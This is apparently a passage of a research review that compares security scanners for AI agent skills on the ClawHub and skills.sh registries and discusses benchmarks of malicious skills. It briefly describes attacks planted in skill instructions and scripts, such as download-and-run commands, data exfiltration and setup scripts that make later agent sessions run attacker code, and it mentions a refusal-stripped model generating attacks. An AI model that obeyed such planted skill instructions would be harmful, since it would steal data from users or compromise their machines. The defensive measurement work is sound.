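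VirusTotal and static analysis flagged similar numbers of skills, so their kappa could have been as high as 0.91. It was 0.054, about 6% of that maximum. VirusTotal flagged 13% of the skills that static analysis flagged, compared with 8% of all skills. The score is low mainly because the two scanners flagged different skills, not because they flagged at different rates. VirusTotal and SkillSpector reached 28% of their maximum kappa, and SkillSpector flagged 63% of the skills that VirusTotal flagged.

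Even the 468 skills that all three scanners flagged are weaker evidence of consensus than they seem. SkillSpector flagged 80% of the skills that both static analysis and VirusTotal flagged, and 79% of those that static analysis flagged but VirusTotal did not. For skills that static analysis flags, VirusTotal's result is therefore almost no help in predicting whether SkillSpector will flag them too.

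Koc and colleagues, like OpenClaw, attribute the low overlap to specialisation, with each scanner inspecting a different part of the risk. This is plausible, but the pattern of overlap does not fit it well. They describe VirusTotal and static analysis as examining the files in the package, and SkillSpector as also analysing the instructions and the powers a skill declares. If so, the two file scanners should overlap most, but they overlap least relative to what was possible. Static analysis may be closer to SkillSpector because both search text for fixed patterns.

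VirusTotal and static analysis may disagree because they are good at finding different attacks, or mostly because they raise unrelated false alarms. Their kappa is almost the same as that of the two scanners with 80% recall in the earlier example, which disagreed only because their false alarms were independent.

Xiong and Zhang (2026) take this more cautious view in *After the Party*, calling low overlap "ambiguous rather than a measure of complementarity". They crawled ClawHub on 22 June, three weeks after the snapshot, and compared VirusTotal, static analysis and a scanner based on a language model. They kept only the 61,990 skills with a usable result from all three. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these skills. Of those, 15,874 were flagged only by the language-model scanner and 446 were flagged by all three.

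Those 446 skills are 0.72% of the total, close to the 0.69% that Koc and colleagues found. Counting missing results as "not flagged", as they did, therefore seems to have made little difference to the overlap. But the registry had changed in the meantime, and the language-model scanner flagged only about 35% of skills, fewer than SkillSpector had in May.

Xiong and Zhang also report that the language-model scanner rated 22,862 skills "suspicious" and one "malicious", while VirusTotal rated 4,643 "suspicious" and 210 "malicious". Nearly all the disagreement is therefore about whether a skill deserves suspicion rather than whether it is malware.

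### Five scanners on skills.sh

Holzbauer and colleagues collected skills from several registries in March 2026, along with the scan results that the registries published. They then ran two further tools on the skills themselves. One was Cisco's scanner. The other was their own analysis, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.3 model rated each skill for risky behaviour such as handling credentials, communicating over a network or arranging to keep running. Because many skills were too long for the model, a script first extracted the relevant parts. The flag rates were:

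| Scanner | ClawHub | skills.sh |
|---|---:|---:|
| ClawHub's own language-model scanner | 41.9% | – |
| VirusTotal | 36.2% | – |
| Gen's Agent Trust Hub | – | 13.8% |
| Snyk | – | 7.7% |
| Socket | – | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.3 analysis | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| Cisco's scanner | 16.7% | 14.0% |

Most of the apparent difference in risk between ClawHub and skills.sh comes from the registries' choice of scanners. Their own scanners flag a far larger share of skills on ClawHub, but the gap shrinks when the same tool examines both. Cisco's scanner flagged 1.2 times as large a share on ClawHub as on skills.sh, and the GPT-5.3 analysis flagged 1.4 times as large a share. Rates also change over time. VirusTotal's rate on ClawHub had dropped to 7.75% by the end of May.

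All five tools used on skills.sh had scanned 27,111 of the same skills. Of these, 8,402 had at least one flag:

| Number of flags | Skills with exactly this many | Skills with at least this many | Share with at least this many | Most expected by chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 6,032 | 8,402 | 31.0% | – |
| 2 | 1,629 | 2,370 | 8.7% | 1,706 |
| 3 | 540 | 741 | 2.7% | 154 |
| 4 | 168 | 201 | 0.74% | 7 |
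| 5 | 33 | 33 | 0.12% | 0.1 |

About 72% of the flagged skills had a flag from only one scanner, and 0.4% had flags from all five. Holzbauer and colleagues conclude that consensus among scanners is rare and that most flags lack support from another tool.

The last column, an addition to their figures, compares agreement among the scanners with chance. The five tools raised 11,747 flags on these skills, an average rate of 8.7% per tool. If each tool had flagged a random 8.7% of skills, about 154 skills would have had three or more flags, and probably none would have had five. Tools flagging at random but at different rates would have agreed less often, so these numbers are upper limits. The actual counts were 741 and 33, so agreement among many scanners is uncommon on skills.sh but far more common than chance would produce.

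This excess does not prove that the skills with many flags are malicious. The scanners could be detecting the same real danger, but some of them also use similar methods, and a long skill with many scripts gives every scanner more to flag. Holzbauer and colleagues treat scan results as alerts, not labels, and checked some of the flagged skills against the GitHub projects that contained them.

The 27,111 skills for which all five tools returned a result are also not typical of the registry. The average flag rate across all the skills that each tool scanned was 13.3%, about 1.5 times the rate in this shared set.

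Holzbauer and colleagues also report that the GPT-5.3 analysis flagged 33% of the skills that Cisco's scanner flagged, while Cisco's scanner flagged 10.2% of those that the GPT-5.3 analysis flagged. The percentages differ because the GPT-5.3 analysis flagged about three times as many skills. Together, they imply a Jaccard overlap of about 0.08. The highest overlap possible with such unequal flag rates is about 0.31, so the unequal rates explain only part of the disagreement.

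On skills.sh, the registry's own three scanners overlap about as little as ClawHub's. At least one of them flagged 12,004 of 62,219 skills. They raised 14,274 flags in total, so at least 81% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner.

The "at least one flag" rule gives even more alarming results when applied to repositories, meaning GitHub projects that contain one or more skills. Although 19% of skills had a flag, 46% of repositories contained at least one flagged skill. The share was 61% among repositories whose skills had more than 1,000 installations, but only 16% of individual skills with that many installations had a flag. A repository with more skills has more chances to get a flag. If each of five skills had an independent 19% chance of being flagged, the repository would have about a 65% chance of containing at least one flagged skill. Someone who avoided every repository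 with a flag would rule out many of the registry's most popular repositories.

### Flags by registry verdict

ClawHub's data also make it possible to compare each scanner's flags with the final registry verdict. The verdict is a silver label, which means that automated review produced it and no human checked it. The judge model reported high confidence in 87.1% of its verdicts, but a different model or different instructions could have drawn the line between "clean" and "suspicious" elsewhere. The table shows the share of skills with each verdict that each scanner flagged:

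| Registry verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Static analysis | SkillSpector | No flag |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

Suspicious verdicts were most associated with SkillSpector, and malicious verdicts with VirusTotal. SkillSpector flagged three quarters of the suspicious skills but only 14 of the 206 malicious ones. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the malicious skills and about an eighth of the suspicious ones.

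Likelihood ratios show how much each scanner's flag changed the odds that a skill was malicious, if the "malicious" verdict is treated as correct. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of skills with that verdict and 7.5% of all others, so its flag multiplied the odds by almost 10. A static analysis flag roughly doubled them. A SkillSpector flag divided them by about seven, because SkillSpector flagged 6.8% of skills with that verdict and 48.8% of the rest. Any rule that adds up the three flags therefore treats SkillSpector's flag as evidence that a skill is malicious, although in this snapshot it was evidence against that.

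Even among the 5,225 skills that VirusTotal flagged, only 150 (2.9%) got the verdict "malicious", while 35% got "clean". Of the skills that at least one of the three scanners flagged, 43% got a clean verdict.

Most suspicious verdicts rested on a different kind of concern. For 56.3% of suspicious skills, SkillSpector was the only scanner to raise a flag. One was a controller for Roku television devices, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer. Koc and colleagues consider it genuine, but it included ways to send commands through Telegram or a local channel without clear access control and did not properly disclose them, which are problems a virus scanner would not be expected to flag.

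SkillSpector's score matched the judge model's verdicts better than its flag alone did. Clean skills averaged a score of 22 out of 100 and 1.9 findings, while suspicious skills averaged 59 and 6.5. But a skill with many findings was not necessarily judged malicious. OpenClaw mentions one with 173 SkillSpector findings that ClawScan rated only "suspicious".

SkillSpector's very low flag rate on malicious skills is harder to explain. Koc and colleagues presume that the evidence against these skills was in their bundled code or origin, neither of which SkillSpector fully observes. But SkillSpector can read code. In OpenClaw's sample output for Trail of Bits' deliberately malicious spreadsheet skill, SkillSpector reports a high-severity problem in the bundled Python script.

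Missing results could partly explain SkillSpector's 6.8% figure. SkillSpector had no usable result for 1,247 skills in the snapshot, and these count as not flagged. Koc and colleagues report that 192 of the 206 malicious skills had no SkillSpector findings at all, even though clean skills averaged nearly two. They also describe most of the malicious skills as outside SkillSpector's "resolved semantic-advisory surface", which may mean many of the scans never finished. If so, the 6.8% figure understates what SkillSpector would have flagged had they finished.

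Some of the 150 flags behind VirusTotal's 72.8% may come from a language model's reading of the skills' instructions. Koc and colleagues take the figure as a sign that these skills contained malware in their bundled files, but the procedure that OpenClaw announced in February relied on the verdict of Code Insight, VirusTotal's language-model tool. In the snapshot, VirusTotal rated a skill for removing image backgrounds "suspicious" even though none of 66 engines had flagged it.

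No scanner flagged the skills in the remaining 50 malicious verdicts, so no rule for combining the scanners' flags could have found them. According to Koc and colleagues, the judge model based these verdicts on its other inputs, such as the skill's origin.

### What a two-of-three vote would catch

Majority voting is the simplest way to turn three results into one. On ClawHub it would have missed most of the skills with a malicious verdict. Koc and colleagues do not calculate this or list the combinations of flags for the 206 malicious skills, but their totals allow only a narrow range:

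1. Fifty of the 206 skills had no flag, so 156 had at least one.
2. VirusTotal, static analysis or both flagged 74.8% of the 206, which is 154 skills. VirusTotal raised 150 flags and static analysis 26, a total of 176, so the two must have flagged 22 of the same skills.
3. The other 2 of the 156 skills had a flag from SkillSpector alone. SkillSpector's remaining 12 flags were on skills that VirusTotal or static analysis had also flagged.
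4. If all 12 were among the 22 skills that already had two flags, the vote would catch 22 skills. If none were, it would catch 34.

The result compares poorly with simpler rules:

| Rule | Skills flagged | Malicious verdicts caught, out of 206 |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least 1 of 3 | 35,600 | 156 |
| At least 2 of 3 | 6,447 | 22 to 34 |
| All 3 | 468 | 0 to 12 |
| VirusTotal alone | 5,225 | 150 |

The vote would flag over 1,200 more skills than VirusTotal alone but catch less than a quarter as many of the malicious ones. Between 0.3% and 0.5% of the skills it flagged would have a malicious verdict, barely more than the 0.3% in the registry as a whole. A registry that removed every flagged skill would take down more than 6,400 skills with milder verdicts and leave up at least 172 of the 206 with a malicious verdict.

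The majority vote is poor at identifying malicious skills because SkillSpector was one of the agreeing scanners in 98% of the cases where two or more agreed, and it rarely flagged the skills that the judge labeled malicious. The vote is much better at identifying suspicious skills. SkillSpector and at least one other scanner flagged about 4,850 skills with a suspicious verdict, so at least three quarters of the skills that a majority of scanners flagged had that verdict, compared with 38% of all skills. The vote would still miss about four fifths of the suspicious skills.

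These comparisons probably make the individual scanners look better than they are, because the judge model saw all three results before deciding. If a VirusTotal flag made the judge more likely to call a skill malicious, VirusTotal's 72.8% partly measures its influence on the judge. SkillSpector and the judge both use language models, so they may also share errors that make SkillSpector's flags match the suspicious verdicts. The judge gave a milder verdict to 97% of the skills that VirusTotal flagged, so it did not simply copy VirusTotal, but the data cannot show how much VirusTotal influenced it. The overlap between the scanners is unaffected because it does not depend on the judge's verdict.

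The snapshot also covers only the latest public versions of skills, mostly in English, from one registry on one date. OpenClaw was already using VirusTotal to ban publishers of known malware automatically, so some of the easiest cases may have been removed before Koc and colleagues collected their data.

With only 206 malicious verdicts, a single attack campaign could also greatly change the percentages. Attackers often publish many copies of the same skill. When Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from a collection of 703 malicious skills found in public registries, 193 remained. If the 206 contain a similar share of copies, VirusTotal's 150 flags may represent only a few dozen distinct skills.

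## Whether differing reports describe the same risk

Overlap counts show whether two scanners flag the same skill, but not whether they flag it for the same reason. They may have found unrelated problems, or they may have put the same command under different categories. Category names are of limited help because each scanner has its own list. Gao and colleagues, who compared the four reports on *voice-message*, built a common classification of skill risks, translated the scanners' categories into it, and measured how much the reports overlapped.

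### Three questions about a finding

The classification draws on 34 academic papers, 15 industry reports and standards, and the definitions that scanners and test collections already use. These sources sort threats by different aspects. "Supply chain" is about how a threat arrives, "prompt injection" about how it works, and "data exfiltration" about what the attacker gains. One attack can be all three, so a list that mixes them will have overlapping categories. Gao and colleagues therefore ask three separate questions:

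| Question | Name | Some possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the threat enter? | Source | Supply chain, outside content that the agent reads, user input |
| How does it operate? | Mechanism | Code execution, dependency manipulation, instruction manipulation, privilege abuse |
| What does it achieve or try to achieve? | Target | Information theft, system damage, persistent control |

A sentence that persuades an agent to reveal a password has the same target as a script that reads the password and sends it elsewhere, but a different mechanism. There are nine mechanisms and seven targets, and a finding can have several of each. Two researchers assigned the categories independently, and a third person settled their disagreements. Where a definition did not answer a question, they recorded the answer as undetermined.

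### What category names leave out

Gao and colleagues applied the three questions to 168 threat categories from four scanners, a security standard and a catalogue of detection rules. The source was undetermined for only four categories and the mechanism for 11, but 99 (58.9%) had no stated consequence. Cisco's definition of "Supply Chain Attack" is typical. It mentions the injection of malicious packages or tools, which answers the first two questions, but doesn't specify whether the attacker wants passwords, computing power or something else.

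They also compared the definitions of 90 pairs of categories from scanners and three collections of test skills. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) built one of these collections from 3,944 malicious skills labelled by behaviour.

| Relation between the two definitions | Pairs |
|---|---:|
| They cover exactly the same cases | 1 |
| One covers everything in the other, and more | 9 |
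| They share some cases, but each also has its own | 26 |
| They share no cases | 54 |

Of the 90 pairs, 36 (40%) overlapped in meaning, but only one pair was equivalent. It matched "Persistence mechanisms" in Caterpillar, a scanner from the company Alice, with "Persistence" in MalSkillBench. Both cover ways for malicious code to keep running, such as startup scripts and scheduled tasks. Categories with the same name could still differ in scope. Caterpillar and SkillSpector both have a category called "Data Exfiltration", but Caterpillar's covers only outbound transfers with two common command-line tools, while SkillSpector's also covers collecting secrets and inspecting sensitive folders.

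Gao and colleagues chose pairs with different numbers of answers in common to see a range of relations, so the 40% is not an estimate for all possible pairs.

Scanners also differ in how finely they divide risks. NVIDIA's *scanning agent skills* lists 17 categories for SkillSpector, one more than the tool's project page lists, while Caterpillar has eight. A single Caterpillar category may therefore overlap with several SkillSpector categories.

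### One command under several names

For example, the malicious skill *metamask* contains a command that downloads a script from a remote server and immediately runs it. Cisco's scanner labels this a "Supply Chain Attack" and emphasises that the skill installs a dependency without pinning its version. Caterpillar labels the same command "Data Exfiltration", although its finding describes remote code execution.

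Gao and colleagues translate Cisco's finding as dependency manipulation and Caterpillar's as code execution. The two reports therefore share no mechanism and have an overlap of zero, even though both scanners flagged the same command for much the same reason. Both translations are accurate, because the command installs unverified software by running remote code. Caterpillar's own label is harder to justify, because the command itself only downloads something, and whether any data leaves the machine depends on the script that the server sends.

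Caterpillar's documentation would allow another label. The tool's README, reproduced in Pkg Stats' *@alice-io/caterpillar*, defines data exfiltration as using the download tools curl or wget to contact external servers, and it includes "remote script execution" under supply chain attacks. A download-and-run command fits both categories. If Caterpillar had labeled the command a supply chain attack, the two scanners might have appeared to agree.

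Alice's *Essential Skills Security*, the scanner's website, has narrower definitions. It defines data exfiltration as sending sensitive data to unauthorised destinations, and supply chain as tampering with packages, dependencies or build processes. The *metamask* command fits the first definition poorly and the second only loosely. The website and the README each list eight categories, but only six are on both lists. SkillSpector would probably classify the command as Cisco does, since ClawHub's *Skill Security Scanner* shows "External Script Fetching" under SkillSpector's "Supply Chain" heading.

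### Three situations behind a mismatch

The reports on *Metamask* describe the same risk under different names. Cisco and Caterpillar both report risks in how *Agent Browser*, another malicious sample, installs packages. Cisco also reports that the commands in the skill's instructions do not match the permissions it declares. This is a separate risk, and a user who treated it as another name for the installation problem would miss it. For *voice-message*, Snyk gives a credential warning, but Socket and Agent Trust Hub have no corresponding finding.

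These situations call for different responses:

| Situation | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Same risk, different names | Both findings object to the same behaviour in the same command or sentence | Count one risk, and read both descriptions |
| Different risks | The findings concern different content, or different problems with the same content | Check each finding separately, since both may be right |
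| One scanner silent | One report has no matching finding | Find out whether that scanner reads this content and has a rule for the risk |

A missing finding is the hardest result to interpret. The scanner may have examined the command and judged it acceptable, but it may also have no rule for that risk or be unable to read the file. Cisco AI Defense's *Skill Scanner* warns that "no findings" means only that the tool detected no known threat pattern. The tool has separate components that trace how data moves through Python files, check compiled Python and, optionally, look up binary files on VirusTotal. The meaning of a missing finding therefore depends on which components the user switched on.

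This kind of silence may also explain why SkillSpector flagged so few of ClawHub's malicious skills, if Koc and colleagues are right that the evidence against those skills was mostly in bundled code.

### How often the reports matched

To study skills in ordinary use, Gao and colleagues searched for skills listed on both skills.sh and ClawHub. They found 1,082 candidates and kept the 386 that had readable reports from SkillSpector, Snyk, Socket and Agent Trust Hub. They left out ClawHub's static scanner and VirusTotal because the results of both varied little across these skills.

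The malicious skills in the study were 350 samples from MalSkillBench, each scanned with Cisco's scanner, SkillSpector and Caterpillar. Caterpillar ran in its offline mode, which matches patterns without a language model. All three scanners produced usable reports for 317 samples.

They then listed the mechanisms in each scanner's report on a skill and calculated the Jaccard overlap between the lists. If one scanner reports code execution and privilege abuse, and another reports code execution and instruction manipulation, they share one mechanism out of three and the overlap is 0.33. The averages cover only skills for which at least one of the two scanners reported a mechanism:

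| Pair | Skills counted | Mean Jaccard overlap |
|---|---:|---:|
| **386 marketplace skills** | | |
| Snyk and Agent Trust Hub | 274 | 0.169 |
| SkillSpector and Snyk | 206 | 0.059 |
| SkillSpector and Agent Trust Hub | 271 | 0.052 |
| SkillSpector and Socket | 115 | 0.007 |
| Socket and Agent Trust Hub | 252 | 0.001 |
| Snyk and Socket | 152 | 0.000 |
| **317 malicious skills** | | |
| Cisco and Caterpillar | 308 | 0.171 |
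| SkillSpector and Caterpillar | 237 | 0.056 |
| Cisco and SkillSpector | 290 | 0.028 |

Socket's near-zero scores are weak evidence of how it classifies risks, because the published counts imply that it reported a mechanism for only three of the 386 skills. Its average overlap with SkillSpector could not have exceeded about 0.03 even if the two had agreed perfectly on all three.

Silence also explains most of the low score for SkillSpector and Snyk:

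| Mechanisms reported by SkillSpector and Snyk | Skills |
|---|---:|
| None from either | 180 |
| From SkillSpector only | 55 |
| From Snyk only | 92 |
| From both, with none in common | 37 |
| From both, with some in common | 17 |
| From both, with identical lists | 5 |

In 147 of the 206 skills with any reported mechanism (71%), only one of the two scanners reported one. Different names for the same risk could explain the 37 skills where both scanners reported mechanisms but shared none, and part of the mismatch in the 17 where they shared only some. Even if all 37 were cases like *metamask*, skills where one scanner reported no mechanism would still be about four times as common. Where both scanners reported a mechanism, their average overlap was about 0.21. The figure for Snyk and Agent Trust Hub was about 0.36, so these two often agreed at least partly when both reported a mechanism.

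Gao and colleagues also counted each pair of a skill and a mechanism once, however many scanners reported it. Only one scanner reported 79.9% of the 773 pairs for the marketplace skills and 82.4% of the 828 pairs for the malicious skills. These shares are high partly because one scanner in each group reported far more than the others. Agent Trust Hub reported 559 of the marketplace pairs, while the other three scanners together reported 355. Even if all 355 had been among Agent Trust Hub's 559, about 36% of those 559 would still have come from it alone. The same calculation for Cisco on the malicious skills gives 37%. Unequal volume therefore explains a good part of the single-scanner shares, but not most of them.

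A few scanners reported nearly all of the pairs. Agent Trust Hub and SkillSpector together reported 91.5% of the marketplace pairs. Adding Snyk brought the total to 100%, so Socket reported none that the other three had missed. On the malicious skills, Cisco and Caterpillar together reported 94.2% of the pairs.

Many differences between reports could still be real, since malicious skills usually do several things. Gao and colleagues found at least two mechanisms in 85.5% of the 317 samples and at least two targets in 53.3%. The median skill had three mechanisms. If two scanners each report one of those three at random, they will name different ones two-thirds of the time, and both will be correct. The percentages and the median are provisional because they include answers that a language model proposed, based on the reports and the skills' content, to fill gaps left by the category definitions.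 Software checked that the supporting quotations were genuine, but no human has yet reviewed the additions.

### Where the comparison can mislead

The overlap figures rely on each finding's category, not on the evidence quoted in it. As *metamask* shows, this can make scanners that agree appear to disagree. It can also make different findings look like agreement, because the method counts two scanners as sharing a mechanism if both report code execution in the same skill, even when they flag different commands. A few categories have no determined mechanism, so a scanner that reported something can appear to have reported nothing.

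Sorting by category can also merge findings that differ. For the malicious skill *botroast*, Cisco reports three problems under "Data Exfiltration". The skill tells the agent to submit data every 24 hours if a timer is on, to widen the collection to anything in the workspace, and to read personal files and send them to an outside service. Gao and colleagues read the skill and classified these as trigger abuse, privilege abuse and code execution, all with information theft as the target, which is the only part Cisco's category name identifies.

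Gao and colleagues did not count how many mismatches were cases like *metamask*. The 79.9% and 82.4% therefore measure how often the translated categories differ. The share of risks that only one scanner noticed could be lower or higher than these figures.

A long list of mechanisms doesn't make a scanner accurate either. A scanner that reported all nine mechanisms for every skill would supply 100% of the pairs and make every other scanner look redundant. Nobody checked whether the findings on the 386 marketplace skills were correct. Gao and colleagues also had scan results for 500 supposedly harmless skills, but did not calculate false positive rates from them because nobody had confirmed that they were harmless. A registry that kept only Agent Trust Hub and SkillSpector because they supply 91.5% of the pairs would drop Snyk, the only one of the four scanners that blocked *voice-message*.

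The malicious samples are also limited because the scanners received only each skill's SKILL.md file. Guo and colleagues describe attacks that put malicious code in separate scripts, and others that split the work between the instructions and a script so that neither looks fully malicious alone. In *project-init*, for example, a setup script changes the agent's settings so that every later session downloads and runs the attacker's code. A scanner without access to that script could not inspect the change. The results for malicious skills therefore mostly compare how scanners read instructions and the commands written into them, and show little about how they analyze bundled code.

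The samples are probably also less varied than you would expect of 350 skills. Gao and colleagues kept skills with rarer behaviour labels and filled the remaining places from the most common label. This fits MalSkillBench, where 609 of the 703 skills from public registries had the label "malware delivery" and only 94 had any other. Two accounts published 81% of the 703, and 86.3% used the same trick of telling the agent or user to install a fake prerequisite. If the 350 came from this group, a few attackers' templates could account for much of the 82.4%. The trick also works mainly through text in SKILL.md, so the missing scripts may matter less for these samples than for malicious skills in general.

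Classification rules also affect the results. None of the 317 samples was assigned the target "financial theft", although Guo and colleagues found that 247 of the 703 registry skills went after cryptocurrency wallets, recovery phrases or particular blockchains. This is likely because stealing a wallet's keys counts as information theft.

### Comparison with established risk lists

Researchers who compare static-analysis tools for ordinary software have the same problem, and often translate the tools' warnings into the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a community list of software and hardware weaknesses. *A Comprehensive Study on Quality Assurance Tools for Java* (2023) describes matching the tools' rules to CWE entries by hand. Some rules fit no entry, and several rules can share one. For example, the rules "EqualsHashCode" and "BadAnnotationImplementation" from the tool Error Prone both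 map to "Object Model Violation". Two warnings with the same CWE number may therefore concern different mistakes.

The *metamask* command would have yet another name under CWE. Semgrep's *curl-pipe-bash*, a rule for commands that download a script and run it, assigns them to CWE-95, "Eval Injection". The rule's explanation is that an attacker who controls the server could insert malicious code. That explanation fits a careless author's mistake, but the author of *metamask* meant harm. CWE is a list of weaknesses, so it suits skills with vulnerabilities better than skills that work as their malicious authors intended.

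Comparing where warnings occur can avoid some of these problems. *A Critical Comparison on Six Static Analysis Tools* (Lenarduzzi, Lujan and colleagues, 2021) paired warnings with similar definitions from different Java tools, then checked whether the paired warnings appeared in the same parts of the code in 47 projects, down to the line for the five tools that reported line numbers. There was little or no agreement. The study also included a manual check of between 367 and 384 warnings from each tool, which found precision ranging from 18% to 86%, so the warnings that only one tool raised were not all useful additions. A similar study of skill scanners could match findings by the command or sentence they quote, then compare their names. It would count the two *metamask* findings as a match.

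A security list made for skills doesn't solve the naming problem either. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, begins its *Agentic Skills Top10 v0.5* with "Malicious Skills" and "Supply Chain Compromise", and the *metamask* command could belong to both. Other entries, such as "Over-Privileged Skills", describe weaknesses. "Poor Scanning" and "No Governance" are failings of the organisation using the skills, so no scanner could report them for a particular skill. The list pairs each risk with ways to reduce it, which makes it more useful for planning defences than for matching findings.

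Gao and colleagues want scanner vendors to maintain a shared classification and keep the evidence behind each finding. The evidence would help users sooner, because users who see the same command quoted in two reports can match the findings before the vendors agree on a name.

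## Checking skill verdicts against known answers

Comparing scanners with one another cannot show which is right, so someone has to establish by other means whether a skill is malicious. Several teams did this in 2026 by building collections of labelled skills and running scanners on them. Others re-examined skills that scanners had already flagged. The results look contradictory at first, because some scanners catch more than 90% of the malicious skills in a collection, yet nearly all the flags that people have followed up in ordinary use were false alarms.

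### Where the labels come from

Most of the malicious skills in MalSkillBench are artificial. Guo and colleagues took 703 of the 3,944 from public registries and 27 from the test suites of existing scanners. They generated the other 3,214 in these steps:

1. A language model modified not to refuse harmful requests combined an ordinary skill with examples of known attacks.
2. A coding agent loaded the new skill in an isolated environment and received a request that matched the skill's advertised purpose.
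3. Monitoring software recorded the agent's file, process and network activity, and a second language model judged whether the intended harm had occurred.
4. A skill that failed went back to the first model for revision, up to three times.

About 86% of the candidates passed. Two researchers checked a random 300 of these and disputed none of the labels. But a skill that attacks through instructions alone also passed if the agent noticed the attack and refused. Those samples may be unusually easy to detect for scanners built on language models similar to the agent's.

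The labels on MalSkillBench's 4,000 harmless skills are weaker. Guo and colleagues took the most-downloaded skills on ClawHub and treated them as harmless because they were popular and had passed the registry's screening. VirusTotal was part of that screening, so some harmless skills that it flagged had probably been excluded before the test began.

In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard. They merged malicious skills from 11 public collections, including MalSkillBench, removed duplicates and kept the original labels. They accepted only 2,251 of 48,217 candidates for the harmless group, rejecting those considered harmless mainly because no scanner had flagged them. None of MalSkillBench's 4,000 qualified. Even so, 34 skills were labelled malicious in one collection and harmless in another, so they excluded them.

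Tencent's Zhuque Lab and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, built SkillTrustBench. It has a middle group of about 1,000 skills that are suspicious or vulnerable but not malicious. Its malicious skills include real and synthetic ones, as well as ordinary skills with an attack inserted. SkillTrustBench and MalSkillBench supply about four fifths of the malicious skills in MaliciousSkillBench, so results on the three collections are not independent.

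In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) made a smaller set to test their own static scanner. They made 199 malicious samples by inserting attacks into real skills, and created another 67 directly. They sampled the harmless skills from a public collection of 138,133.

| Collection | Malicious skills | Harmless skills |
|---|---:|---:|
| MalSkillBench | 3,944 | 4,000 |
| MaliciousSkillBench | 7,505 | 2,235 |
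| SkillTrustBench | 2,863 | 1,643 |
| SkillsMetric | 266 | 2,000 |

### Recall and false positives

Guo and colleagues ran 12 scanner configurations on MalSkillBench. The last column of this table, calculated from their counts, is the likelihood ratio of a flag:

| Scanner | Recall | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentry, with language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 4.2 |
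| Cisco, with language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 2.5 |
| A.I.G | 86.6% | 15.5% | 5.6 |
| SkillScan-Security | 84.0% | 63.6% | 1.3 |
| LLM Guard | 44.6% | 30.4% | 1.5 |
| Cisco, static only | 35.6% | 9.6% | 3.7 |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 2.1% | 14 |
| Sentry, static only | 28.7% | 13.7% | 2.1 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 216 |
| Panguard, static only | 18.6% | 5.7% | 3.2 |
| SkillScan | 14.5% | 6.1% | 2.4 |
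| Skill Security Scan | 8.7% | 21.5% | 0.4 |

No scanner combined high recall with few false alarms. Skill Security Scan flagged a larger share of the harmless skills than of the malicious ones, so in this collection a skill it flagged was more likely to be harmless than one it didn't.

Turning on the language model in Cisco's scanner raised recall from 36% to 93% but nearly quadrupled the false positive rate. A flag was therefore slightly stronger evidence of malice with the model off. The lack of a flag was much stronger evidence of safety with the model on, dividing the odds of malice by about nine, compared with 1.4 without it. Using a language model also slows scanning. In tests on 200 skills in *SkillSentry* (2026), SkillSpector took about 2 seconds per skill without one and 22 seconds with one.

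VirusTotal's figure of 216 is too good to rely on because it rests on four false alarms among skills that VirusTotal had already helped to screen. In the May ClawHub snapshot, VirusTotal flagged 4.4% of the skills with a clean registry verdict, more than 40 times its false-alarm rate on MalSkillBench.

Wang and colleagues' results for three scanners were much worse. They tested them on 839 malicious and 545 harmless skills, alongside a simple model that they had trained to recognise malicious skills by the words they contain:

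| Detector | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Word-based model | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Cisco, static only | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillSpector, static only | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The detectors received only each skill's main instruction text, so the test didn't measure how well they inspect bundled scripts. At least 720 of the malicious skills came from one collection, SkillHarm, and 455 of the harmless ones came from another. The figures may therefore depend as much on those two collections as on the scanners.

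The word-based model's false positive rate depended heavily on which collections it was tested on. When Wang and colleagues tested it on new skills from the collections it was trained on, its recall was 96% and its false positive rate was 9%. On skills from other collections, recall barely changed but the false positive rate rose to 62%. The model had mostly learned to treat unfamiliar skills as malicious. A vendor that tests a scanner on the kind of skills used to develop it could publish a similarly misleading figure.

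The SkillTrustBench leaderboard, described in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), compares language models running inside a single scanner, A.I.G, so it can't show whether A.I.G is better than its competitors. Recall was close to 100%, while the false positive rate varied between models. Zhuque Lab made both the scanner and the test. Wang and colleagues' word-based model, trained without any skills from SkillTrustBench, caught 85% of the benchmark's malicious skills but flagged 76% of its harmless ones.

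Chen and colleagues' scanner had 62% recall and 63% precision on their own samples, which implies a false positive rate of about 5%. When they ran it on the main instruction files of all 138,133 skills in the public collection, it flagged 1.75%. They inspected the highest-scoring skills by hand and found mostly legitimate security tools, such as antivirus scanners and penetration-testing kits.

### Results by type of attack

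A single recall figure hides large differences between attacks. These are the results for MalSkillBench's generated skills, sorted by where the attack is:

| Scanner | In code | In instructions | Split between both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentry, with language model | 99.8% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| Cisco, with language model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 98.9% |
| A.I.G | 99.2% | 74.8% | 99.1% |
| Cisco, static only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 72.0% |

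Attacks in instructions were the hardest for all four configurations to catch. A.I.G and Cisco's scanner with a language model did worst on skills that put biased or false content into the agent's answers, catching 36% and 32% of them. Sentry caught more than 91% of every type of harmful behaviour, so Guo and colleagues' own figures for Sentry don't support their statement that even the strongest scanner "collapses" on these attacks.

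Chen and colleagues sorted their samples into 16 types, including these:

| Type of attack | Samples | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sending private data out | 28 | 93% |
| Plainly written dangerous commands | 29 | 83% |
| Leaving a permanent backdoor | 11 | 64% |
| Manipulating the agent through text | 12 | 42% |
| Running a script from a remote server | 29 | 28% |
| Deleting or damaging the user's files | 11 | 0% |

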